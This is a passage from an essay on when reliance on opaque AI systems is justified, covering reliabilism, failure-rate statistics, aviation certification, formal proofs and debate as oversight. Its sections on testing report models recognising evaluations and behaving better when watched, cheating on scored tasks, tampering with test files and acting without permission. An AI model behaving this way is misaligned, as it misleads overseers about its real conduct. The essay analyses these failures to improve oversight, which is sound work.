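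In medicine, explanations of why a treatment should work have often been less reliable than trials. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene, which many expected to protect them. They had higher rates of lung cancer and death than the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

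There is a good argument for using opaque AI in medicine. Where people know little about causes, tested accuracy is a better reason to rely on a diagnosis than a plausible explanation is, and a hospital that chooses a less accurate system because it provides explanations will miss more diseases. It would be sensible to treat the system like a drug, approving it for the tasks on which it has done well in trials and discouraging other uses.

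The argument is strongest against explanations that are themselves guesses about the body, and weaker against an accurate description of what the system does. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and one learned that asthma lowers the risk. It learned this because hospitals sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. More tests on past patients would have confirmed the pattern, but a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have put asthmatics in danger. Rich Caruana and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that researchers noticed the pattern because that model consisted of readable rules.

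The model accurately predicted who dies given the usual care, which is the question it was tested on. A defender of testing can rightly say that the hospital should test it on the decision it wants to make. But somebody first has to notice that the two questions differ, and in this case people noticed by reading the model.

Drug trials measure what happens to patients, but many tests of medical AI measure only whether the answer was correct. A doctor may ignore a correct diagnosis because she can't make sense of it, so a slightly less accurate system that doctors understand could sometimes leave patients healthier.

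### Computational reliabilism

According to *reliabilism*, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. Someone who sees a cup on the table is justified in believing it is there, even if he knows nothing about optics. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) applied this theory to computer simulations, which take far too many steps for anyone to follow. On their theory, *computational reliabilism*, researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time.

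Goldman didn't require the believer to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do ask researchers for reasons, and they describe four places to look for them:

- Engineers can check that the program solves its equations correctly and that the results match measurements.
- Researchers can see whether models built on different assumptions agree. Two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and the other of whole populations linked by travel, closely agreed on when the epidemic would peak, though the second had 5–10% more of the population falling ill.
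- The techniques used to build the simulation may have a history of working, or of failing, elsewhere.
- Experts can judge whether the assumptions are sound and the results fall in a believable range. Durán and Formanek consider this weak evidence by itself, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

They admit they can't measure how much reliability each source adds. They also can't say where the chain of reasons ends, but this is Yampolskiy's regress again, and it rules out as little here as it did before.

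*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) has since extended the theory to algorithms more generally, but some of the original reasons are weaker for a language model. A language model has no equations it is supposed to solve, so engineers can only compare its answers with the world. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence. The epidemiologists knew how the assumptions of their two simulations differed, but two language models trained on much of the same text may agree because they learned the same mistake.

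One problem with the theory is that being right most of the time can be very easy. If one scan in 200 shows a tumour, a program that always answers "no tumour" is right in 99.5% of cases, yet nobody would be justified in relying on it. Testers can easily fix this by measuring accuracy separately for scans with and without tumours. But they must know which kinds of case to separate, and a general-purpose system handles too many kinds to list.

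Paul Humphreys, whose definition of opacity Durán and Formanek started from, objected that some errors are serious enough to undermine reliability no matter how rare they are. Suppose a face recognition program has an excellent record and then places an innocent person at the scene of a murder. The error barely changes the program's success rate, but Humphreys thought it could be a reason to stop calling it reliable.

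Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) replies that such errors occur when people rely on the wrong signs of reliability or miss some. A face recognition program may have been accurate only for uncovered faces, so its record stopped being a good guide to its accuracy when people put on surgical masks. Two researchers claimed about 95% accuracy at telling criminals from other people by their photographs, but the program was not based on a theory of crime, and Durán thinks high accuracy alone was the wrong sign to rely on. A system called NarxCare flagged a woman as a drug abuser because her pets' prescriptions were in her name, and nobody had checked that it could tell pets' prescriptions from their owner's.

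Durán proposes running the algorithm again under similar conditions to separate bad luck from real faults. If the same serious error recurs, it is probably systematic. This works for stray hardware faults, but it won't help much with neural networks. A network with fixed weights will usually make the same mistake on the same input every time, so nearly all its errors will count as systematic, even one that affects a single input in a billion. Trying many slightly different inputs would be more useful, because it would show how far the error extends.

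Humphreys's objection seems right about some errors. If a doctor writes 50 milligrams instead of 5, it may be a slip. But if she sees nothing wrong with the larger dose when asked, we should doubt her other prescriptions too, because she lacks knowledge we had assumed she had. When an error doesn't reveal a gap like this, its seriousness is a reason to demand a lower failure rate, but not to raise our estimate of the current one.

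Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that the required rate should depend on the stakes. They also object that Durán and Formanek treat reliability as a property of the computer, even though a person forms the belief by reading a screen. Their example is a rescue robot that labels an object "door, 100%". A novice concludes that the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the robot's limits is more careful, so the same output can lead to reliable beliefs in one person and unreliable beliefs in another. The robot also maps radiation, but only from solid objects, and a police officer needs to know this before entering a contaminated laboratory. Testing the robot alone would not show how people interpret its output or whether they know its limits.

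Other critics deny that outside evidence is enough. *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado, 2024) argues that features inside a system are indispensable to its reliability, and Schmidt and Blatt agree that whoever certifies a system needs to know something about its design to anticipate where errors will come from. *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* (Von Eschenbach, 2021) holds that transparency is necessary for trust. Von Eschenbach may be right if trust means more than expecting good results. But psychiatrists are justified in prescribing lithium even though they don't trust it in that richer sense.

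### What a clean record proves

Computational reliabilism has no rule for how many tests are enough. Statisticians can calculate a number if they assume that the tests are independent of one another and are a random sample of the ways people will use the system.

Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of its uses. The chance that it passes *n* tests without failing once is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The larger *p* is, the more surprising a clean run would be. To find the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance, set

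(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians use the *rule of three* to bound the failure rate of a system that has passed every test. After 10,000 tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the system fails fewer than 3 times in 10,000. If the rate were any higher, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. This is different from a 95% probability that the failure rate is that low, which would also depend on what we had reason to believe beforehand. If there is one failure in *n* tests, the bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

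Suppose a model gives disastrous advice once in a million uses. For different numbers of tests, the table shows what we could conclude if the model passed them all, and the chance that at least one would reveal this fault.

| Number of tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate if none fail | Chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 1% |
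| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 95% |

Suppose a model gives disastrous advice once in every million uses. A developer who runs 10,000 tests will almost certainly miss the fault. If people then use the model a billion times a day, it will give disastrous advice about 1,000 times a day, and the tests would not have ruled out a number as high as 300,000.

By this standard, the evidence for human experts is weak. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a serious mistake has shown only that her rate of serious mistakes is below 1%. But she may do only a few hundred operations a year, so her faults harm few people, and other surgeons probably have different faults, while every copy of a model has the same ones. In this respect a model is more like a drug. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has a certain reaction, the drug may still cause it in one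 patient in 1,000, or 10,000 people if ten million take it. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports after they approve a drug.

The assumption of independence can also fail. If testers produce 10,000 prompts by changing the names and numbers in 100 templates, they may learn little more than they would from 100 tests, in which case the bound is closer to 3% than to 0.03%. The rule also requires counting failures, which is hard where standards are fuzzy, as in grading essays.

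Testers can find rare faults much faster by searching for them than by sampling at random. Someone who suspects that a model gives bad advice about a certain combination of drugs can find a one-in-a-million failure in an afternoon. But if the search finds nothing, testers can't calculate a failure rate from that result, because nobody knows how likely the search was to find a fault.

### Aircraft software

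Aviation regulators have faced this problem for decades. They want any failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing to be extremely improbable, which they take to mean about once in a billion flight hours. The figure comes from a rough calculation. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, so accidents from system faults happened about once in ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible failures this serious, so they allowed each one a hundredth of that rate.

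The rule of three also applies to hours of operation. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a program fails less than once in 10⁹ hours, engineers would have to run it for 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure. This would take about 340,000 years on one machine, or 34 years on 10,000 machines. If somebody changed the program during the test, the earlier hours might no longer count.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli reached this conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered having separate teams write versions of the same program and combining the outputs by vote. If the versions failed independently, even mediocre ones would together be extremely reliable. But separately written versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and testing them enough to show that failures are independent at such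 low rates would take about as long as testing the whole system.

In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini looked at what a clean record should lead people to expect. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, they considered someone who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for *t* hours without failing. If this person treats all failure rates as equally plausible at the start, the probability that the program survives another *s* hours is

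t / (t + s)

For s = t, this is one half, so a thousand hours without a failure justify even odds that the next thousand will also be free of failures. Anyone who wants to be confident about a billion hours needs either a comparable amount of experience or very strong reasons for confidence before testing starts. Littlewood and Strigini looked for such reasons in other evidence, including good development methods and experience with similar products, but didn't think it could support confidence in anything close to a billion hours.

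Regulators therefore certify airliners without asking for a measured failure rate for the software. They accept compliance with DO-178, an industry standard whose 1992 edition stated that the available methods of estimating such rates did not give results that deserved enough confidence. The standard sorts programs by how bad a failure would be. For the most critical ones, developers have to link every requirement to code and all of the code to a requirement, and people who didn't do the work have to check much of it. Tests also have to show that each condition in the code can change the result by itself. If a warning should sound when the aircraft is low *and* its wheels are up, the tests have to show that changing only the height switches the warning on or off, and that changing only the position of the wheels does too. Designers also add backup systems, so that one failure is less likely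 to bring the aircraft down.

This supports the reply from existing trust, because passengers rely on software that testing hasn't shown to be as safe as regulators want aircraft to be. But the evidence used in place of a measured failure rate is mostly about how people wrote the code and what each part is for. A neural network offers little evidence of this kind, since a single test may run all of its code and its weights don't correspond to any requirement. To rely on a network to the same degree, people would therefore need other evidence, which neither inspection nor proof has so far supplied for frontier models.

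### When the tests differ from the use

The statistics also hold only if tests resemble use. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its navigation system reused software from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. As Durán recounts, the program had to store the rocket's horizontal velocity as a 16-bit whole number, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 flew a different path, and the value was too large. More Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the fault, because they never produced a velocity that high.

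Some systems, unlike Ariane's software, behave differently when they are being tested. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. American regulators said the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers had uncovered the discrepancy without reading the software, by driving the cars with measuring equipment in the boot.

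Engineers deliberately programmed Volkswagen's cars to recognise tests, but language models can learn to do this without anyone intending it, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

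In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported on a way to train models not to act covertly, for example by withholding information from users. The method seemed to work very well, with the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model falling from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. They also reported that evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested, had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run.

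But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. To find out whether this mattered, the researchers altered the written reasoning and had the models continue from it. Models acted covertly less often when the reasoning mentioned a test and more often when it didn't. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests, and that part wouldn't appear in ordinary use.

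Later tests had the same problem. Anthropic reported that in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, mentioned being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity representing the suspicion of being tested, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. In February 2026, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't think its preliminary results were much evidence either way.

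These percentages come from different tests, so they don't show a trend from one company's models to another's. They also count only what models wrote down. If models still recognised tests but mentioned it less often, the measured rate would fall while the recognition became harder to detect.

Test results can be distorted more or less depending on the kind of test, as well as on how often a model recognises tests overall. Suppose a model behaves perfectly in the tests it recognises and otherwise behaves as it would in real use. If it recognises 20% of tests, a true failure rate of 1% would show up as 0.8%, which hardly matters. If it recognises 95%, the same failure rate would show up as 0.05%. Such a high recognition rate is more likely when testers are looking for the worst behaviour, because they have to invent dramatic situations, such as a model happening to find an email about its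 own replacement. Test requests for ordinary help with a spreadsheet are harder to tell from real ones, but less likely to reveal anything alarming.

People also behave better when watched, but driving tests are still useful. A driving test mostly measures whether someone *can* drive safely, which a learner can't fake for half an hour. It is weaker evidence of whether they will drive safely on an empty road at night, so insurers look at their record of claims. Tests of AI models similarly give better evidence of what a model can do than of what it will choose to do, although a model might also hold back in a test of ability.

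### Two OpenAI models

Even tests of ability can be hard to interpret if the model cheats. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do unaided, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes.

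The two figures differ by a factor of 24, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't bring them closer together, because they rest on different definitions of success. If a model gets a program to pass its tests by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, the run doesn't show whether the model can write the program. Someone deciding whether to give a model such work should probably count the run as a failure, but someone worried about what the model could do against people's wishes has reason to look at the higher figure as well. METR didn't consider either estimate robust, and it had warned in May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

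Testing did find a fault in a later OpenAI model. On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters, the model sometimes did things it had no permission to do in internal tests. OpenAI didn't need to understand the model's weights to discover this, just as the researchers who drove the Volkswagens didn't need to read the software. The case counts against the claim that nobody can check an opaque system, though outsiders can't examine the tests and know about them mainly from the press.

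The doubts about testing are also less of a problem for a result like this than for one that shows no fault. If a model recognises a test and oversteps its limits anyway, it will probably do so in real use as well. Showing that a fault exists doesn't require a representative sample either. If a model oversteps its limits in one task out of 50, about 150 tests have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. If OpenAI then retrains the model and wants to show that this now happens less than once in a million tasks, it will need three million tests without a failure, and the model must be unable to tell that it is being tested.

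## Checking the answers instead of the system

People don't need to test a system three million times if they can check each answer as it arrives. Suppose someone wants to know which two numbers multiply to 8,633. Finding them by hand means dividing by one prime after another until reaching 89, the 24th prime. But if somebody suggests 89 × 97, a single multiplication confirms it. This check works whether the suggestion came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or a neural network with billions of weights. It works even if the network can recognise tests, because the multiplication will show that any wrong answer is wrong.

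### What a certificate needs

The two factors are a certificate for the claim that 8,633 isn't prime. To use a certificate, people also need a checker they trust, in this case multiplication. The checker can be far simpler than whatever found the answer, so people have to trust very little.

A certificate supports only the claim it belongs to. Suppose a program plans a delivery route through 60 towns, with a limit of 900 kilometres. The driver can confirm that the route is under the limit by adding up the distances, but nobody knows of a short certificate that would always confirm that no shorter route exists.

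People have long relied on opaque minds in this way. In 1913 the Indian clerk Srinivasa Ramanujan sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy pages of formulas, mostly without proofs, and he could rarely explain how he had found them. Mathematicians proved many of them and rejected others, including some claims about prime numbers. They didn't have to understand his mind to check his results, but the checking took a great deal of work because he hadn't supplied certificates.

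### Proofs that no person can read

Any competent mathematician is supposed to be able to check a written proof. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof of the four-colour theorem that nobody could check by hand. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Appel and Haken proved that the smallest counterexample would have to contain one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, and that it couldn't contain any of them. Checking the arrangements took more than a thousand hours of computing time.

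The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. Until then, somebody had always been able to check a proof from beginning to end. Now mathematicians had to trust that a computer had done its part correctly, which he thought made the theorem partly a matter of experiment.

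In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis doubted that reading a proof had ever settled much by itself. On their account, mathematicians come to trust a theorem because many of them discuss, teach, generalise and use it. For example, Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and Percy Heawood pointed out the mistake in it 11 years later. De Millo and colleagues concluded that proofs about programs would never earn the same trust, because they are too long and dull for anyone to want to read.

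A proof can earn trust by being checked by a program, as well as by being read by people. Around 2005 Georges Gonthier, a researcher at Microsoft, finished writing out a proof of the four-colour theorem, including the part that needs a computer, in the proof assistant Coq. A *proof assistant* is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. The final checking is done by a small core of the program called the kernel. The social process of building trust now applies to the kernel instead of the proof. Many people have read the kernel and used it on unrelated theorems, so a fault has had many chances to show up.

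People and kernels also tend to catch different mistakes. Yampolskiy quotes a remark that people are usually poor at checking formal correctness but good at noticing weaknesses in a proof. A kernel checks step 40,000 of a proof as reliably as the first, but it can't detect when somebody has proved the wrong theorem.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that they form 372 families of related results and that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a proof assistant.

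OpenAI had been more careful with a smaller batch. On 1 August it published ten results, each with a formal proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). In October, a company representative said that about 50% of the results in the larger collection had been published without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes a warning from the collection's notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

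Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, one of them only to update a citation. The 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the collection, but that isn't an estimate of the error rate, because it includes only what OpenAI noticed in the first day. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he expected more errors.

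Without a formal proof, somebody has to read the paper to check it. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which concerned an earlier set of research problems, that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. If 360 of the manuscripts need such a review and each takes an expert two weeks, that is about 14 years of work for one person, and possibly more if the papers are badly written. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The same mathematician asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and it called at least one prominent result "a serious hallucination". That verdict isn't proof either, and checking it would still require reading the paper.

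### What a Lean proof settles

If Lean accepts a proof, and people have checked that it has no extra axioms or gaps, they can be nearly certain that the formal statement follows from the axioms, however long the proof is and whatever wrote it. Authors can mark an unproved step in Lean with the word "sorry", which a program can easily search for.

Someone still has to read the formal statement, because it may not mean what its author intended. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and a statement that looks like ordinary arithmetic can mean something slightly different. A definition whose conditions contradict one another is more dangerous. If nothing satisfies the definition of a "smooth flow", then every claim about all smooth flows is trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof of it. But the statement and its definitions are usually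 much shorter than the proof, and for famous problems many people have already read the definitions.

A separate question is whether the formal proof matches the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement with a false proof. The statement was that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for every x ≥ −1

and the proof relied on factoring the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong, as x = 0 shows, since the original expression is then 1 and the factored one is −1. They asked the model to write the argument in Lean. It used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a proof that Lean accepted. Anyone who took this as confirmation of the written proof would have been mistaken.

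The researchers found similar mismatches in OpenAI's most famous result, a proof announced in September 2026 that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and writing and checking the formal version took another 17. One lemma in the paper bounds a function and its first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5, so it is a weaker claim. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound from the paper's, using a different argument.

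None of this casts much doubt on the main theorem. Bastounis and colleagues write that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, but they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. OpenAI said its models might have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The danger is to mathematicians who build on the paper, because anyone who uses the lemma with *m* + 4 derivatives is relying on a claim that the cited Lean theorem doesn't establish.

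Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem. As with Rice's theorem, the limit applies to a single procedure that must handle every possible text. A mathematician can still compare one lemma with its Lean version, as Bastounis and colleagues did with some help from GPT-6 Astra.

Later in October OpenAI announced more results, which experts have started to check. One is an algorithm that would disprove the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain problems. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped to formulate the hypothesis in 1999, will lead the checking with Ryan Williams of MIT, according to Inc. Russia. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026) reported that the model found the result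 on 16 October and that a Lean version followed a day later. OpenAI is withholding another result, a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, until a committee of five physicists is convinced of it, so outsiders must rely on the company's word until then.

Even a perfect certificate shows little about the system that produced it. OpenAI told reporters that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, but the same Lean proofs could have come from a year of human help. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks people should treat claims like OpenAI's as unverified until they can use the model and replicate its results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The certified papers also don't show how often the model is right, so a mathematician who can safely rely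 on a certified theorem still doesn't know whether to believe the model's next answer. OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

### Code that nobody has time to read

Most software comes without a certificate, and AI systems can now write it much faster than people can read it. In July 2026, a port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, covered 535,496 lines in 11 days. SmartBear, a software company, studied 2,500 code reviews at Cisco Systems in 2006 and recommended that reviewers read no more than about 500 lines an hour, because they miss more defects at faster speeds. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 1,070 hours, or 27 working weeks, to read the port. About a dozen people could have kept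 pace by reviewing code eight hours a day, but SmartBear also advised against reviewing for more than 90 minutes at a time.

A port is supposed to behave like an existing program, so engineers can run both versions on the same input and compare the results instead of relying on line-by-line reading. Bun's tests are mostly in JavaScript and TypeScript, the languages that Bun runs, so engineers can reuse them on a new version with little change. Reviewers can then concentrate on problems that tests like these tend to miss, such as security holes and faults that appear only when two tasks run at the same moment.

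This substitute has the same limits as any other testing, and the old program's mistakes count as correct in the comparison. Models sometimes cheat by tampering with the test files, so somebody should also check whether those files have changed, which takes minutes instead of months.

A new program has no older version to compare it with, so review capacity matters more. If a team can carefully read 2,000 lines a day and its AI tools write 20,000, nine-tenths of the code either goes unread or waits for review. Other AI systems can read the rest, but they may miss the same mistakes as the system that wrote it. Where people can write an exact specification, certificates would let reviewers read only the specification, which can stay short even as the code gets longer.

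### Advice without a certificate

Suppose a government asks an AI system whether to raise the retirement age. Civil servants can check its sums and look up the studies it cites. But every sentence could be true and the advice still bad if the system left out a better alternative. Seeing the results would take decades, and even then nobody would know how the other policy would have turned out. Choosing a research strategy has the same problem. Both decisions fall under Moor's fuzzy standards. He thought people should judge such decisions mainly by the reasons given for them, which requires someone who can tell good reasons from bad ones.

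In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Wentworth (2023) argues that people who lack expertise in a subject usually can't outsource work on it successfully. Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and some researchers hope that AI systems will do much of it. Wentworth compares these researchers to the client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. A client this confused may misunderstand what the expert tells her. She may also hire someone just as confused, since it takes some expertise to recognise an expert. Worst of all, she won't notice that the work is bad, so she can't improve it by trial and error.

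Jonathan Paulson replied in the discussion of Wentworth's essay that this argument proves far too much. He pointed out that Apple makes iPhones even though Tim Cook couldn't design one by himself, and said that it is often easier to be confident that work is right than to do it. Wentworth answered that outsourcing mostly succeeds for other reasons: the customer could have done each part of the job, is buying a standard product, or benefits from experts who notice one another's mistakes, as doctors do. He guessed that Steve Jobs, unlike Cook, could have done basically any piece of the iPhone's design, down to the standard parts. He gave no evidence for this, and it is hard to believe that one person could have done so.

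A commenter called DirectedEvolution distinguished between problems whose solutions are easy to check and those whose solutions are not. Landing people on the moon was hard, but it was easy to see that it had happened, so President Kennedy could have offered a prize for it without knowing anything about rockets. Louis XV of France could not have bought a smallpox vaccine this way, even with all his money, because nobody in his time had a standard way to test whether a medicine worked. Wentworth roughly agreed, and added that people can learn to verify more as they come to understand a subject. He therefore advises anyone who hopes to outsource alignment research to study alignment first.

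Simon Fischer pointed out that if people could check only what they could do themselves, every problem with easily checked answers would also be easy to solve, and most computer scientists believe that is false. This refutes the sweeping version of the objection, but it applies less well to retirement policy because, as Wentworth replied, computer scientists assume that somebody has already stated the problem exactly. Wentworth also described an app his uncle ordered to track customers for his septic business. His uncle could tell that the app was slow and buggy, but not which developer would have made a better one.

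Steven Byrnes pointed out that if people can't recognise good alignment research, it isn't clear that they should do it themselves instead. Wentworth answered that those who want to outsource the work usually haven't tried hard to understand it. Vanessa Kosoy thought Wentworth had neglected his opponents' main hope, which is that checking an idea is easier than inventing it. She wrote that if this were mostly false, someone who had solved alignment would be no better at convincing others than someone who hadn't.

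Kosoy seems right that checking is usually easier, but an expert who wants to mislead can make it much harder. Another commenter, aysja, worried that an intelligent system could exploit whatever its judges don't know how to measure. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, takes some comfort in other sciences having similar problems of evaluation, which gives companies a commercial reason to solve them. But he warns that mistakes in those fields may matter less and that the solutions may come too late. A commenter on his piece adds that companies can eventually measure a system's capabilities by the revenue it earns, but only fallible people can judge whether it is aligned.

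### Debate

Kosoy thought the best hope against a deceptive AI expert was a form of *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In one of their examples, someone asks where to go on holiday, and one system suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller might not have thought of passports, but can easily judge the point once a debater raises it.

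Irving and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason to expect debate to work where certificates fail. For example, a full proof of the claim that White can force a win within 30 moves from some chess position has to include an answer to every possible reply by Black, so it can be astronomically long. But if two perfect players play the position out, White wins within 30 moves if and only if the claim is true. The judge only has to know the rules and follow that one game.

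More generally, they showed that a judge with limited computing time can settle the problems in a class called NP, which includes factoring, by checking a single written argument. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists think PSPACE is far larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

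The proof requires perfect debaters. If the debater with the winning position makes a mistake, the judge will believe the wrong answer. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a subtler problem, which they called *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater splits a false conclusion into a very large number of plausible steps. The honest debater knows that some step must be wrong but can't find it, and the judge can't distinguish the argument from a sound one.

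In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed debates that an honest system can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent with vastly more. They later addressed obfuscated arguments in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true, so it doesn't have to locate the exact mistake. The result depends on the argument being *stable*, which roughly means that slight changes in these probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. Nobody knows how many real arguments about retirement policy are stable.

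Researchers have tested debate mostly on questions whose answers they already know. In the first experiment, Irving and colleagues had two programs reveal pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that saw only six of them. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Julian Michael and colleagues, 2023) used people as both judges and debaters, and the judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters had read. It compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions one adviser, who is wrong half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Akbir Khan and colleagues, 2024) used language models as the debaters and compared judges who saw a debate with judges who had no help.

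| Experiment | Judge | Comparison | Accuracy in the comparison | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | Image classifier | Six random pixels | 59.4% | 88.9% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | One adviser | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | No help | 60% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language model | No help | 48% | 76% |

The gains look large partly because they are measured against judges who haven't read the story and get no help. Such judges should do little better than chance on a question with two options. The debaters could also quote the story, and a program confirmed for the judge that the quotations were genuine. This gave the judge some evidence that was easy to check, and a debate about retirement policy would offer less of it.

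Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tried a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers randomly assigned which answer the consultant argued for. It also beat a judge working alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. The results were mixed when the debaters' only advantage was greater ability, as in mathematics. This is a serious limitation, because that is the advantage that worries Wentworth.

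Two studies from 2025 are closer to real use. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Salman Rahman and colleagues, found that debate improved people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 by 10% compared with a single AI adviser. But the gain was 15.2% for judges who already held mainstream views and only 4.7% for sceptical judges, who were more likely to start out wrong. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, by Joshua Engels and colleagues, estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a system stronger by the equivalent of 400 chess rating points. The estimate was 51.7% for debate and 10.0% for finding a backdoor hidden in code.

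A success rate of about half would be far too low for checking a multiplication or a Lean proof. It may still be useful to a minister who would otherwise have to take one system's advice on trust, provided that the opposing system mentions what the first left out. If neither system comes up with the better pension scheme, the minister won't hear about it from them.

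## What makes reliance on experts and institutions reasonable

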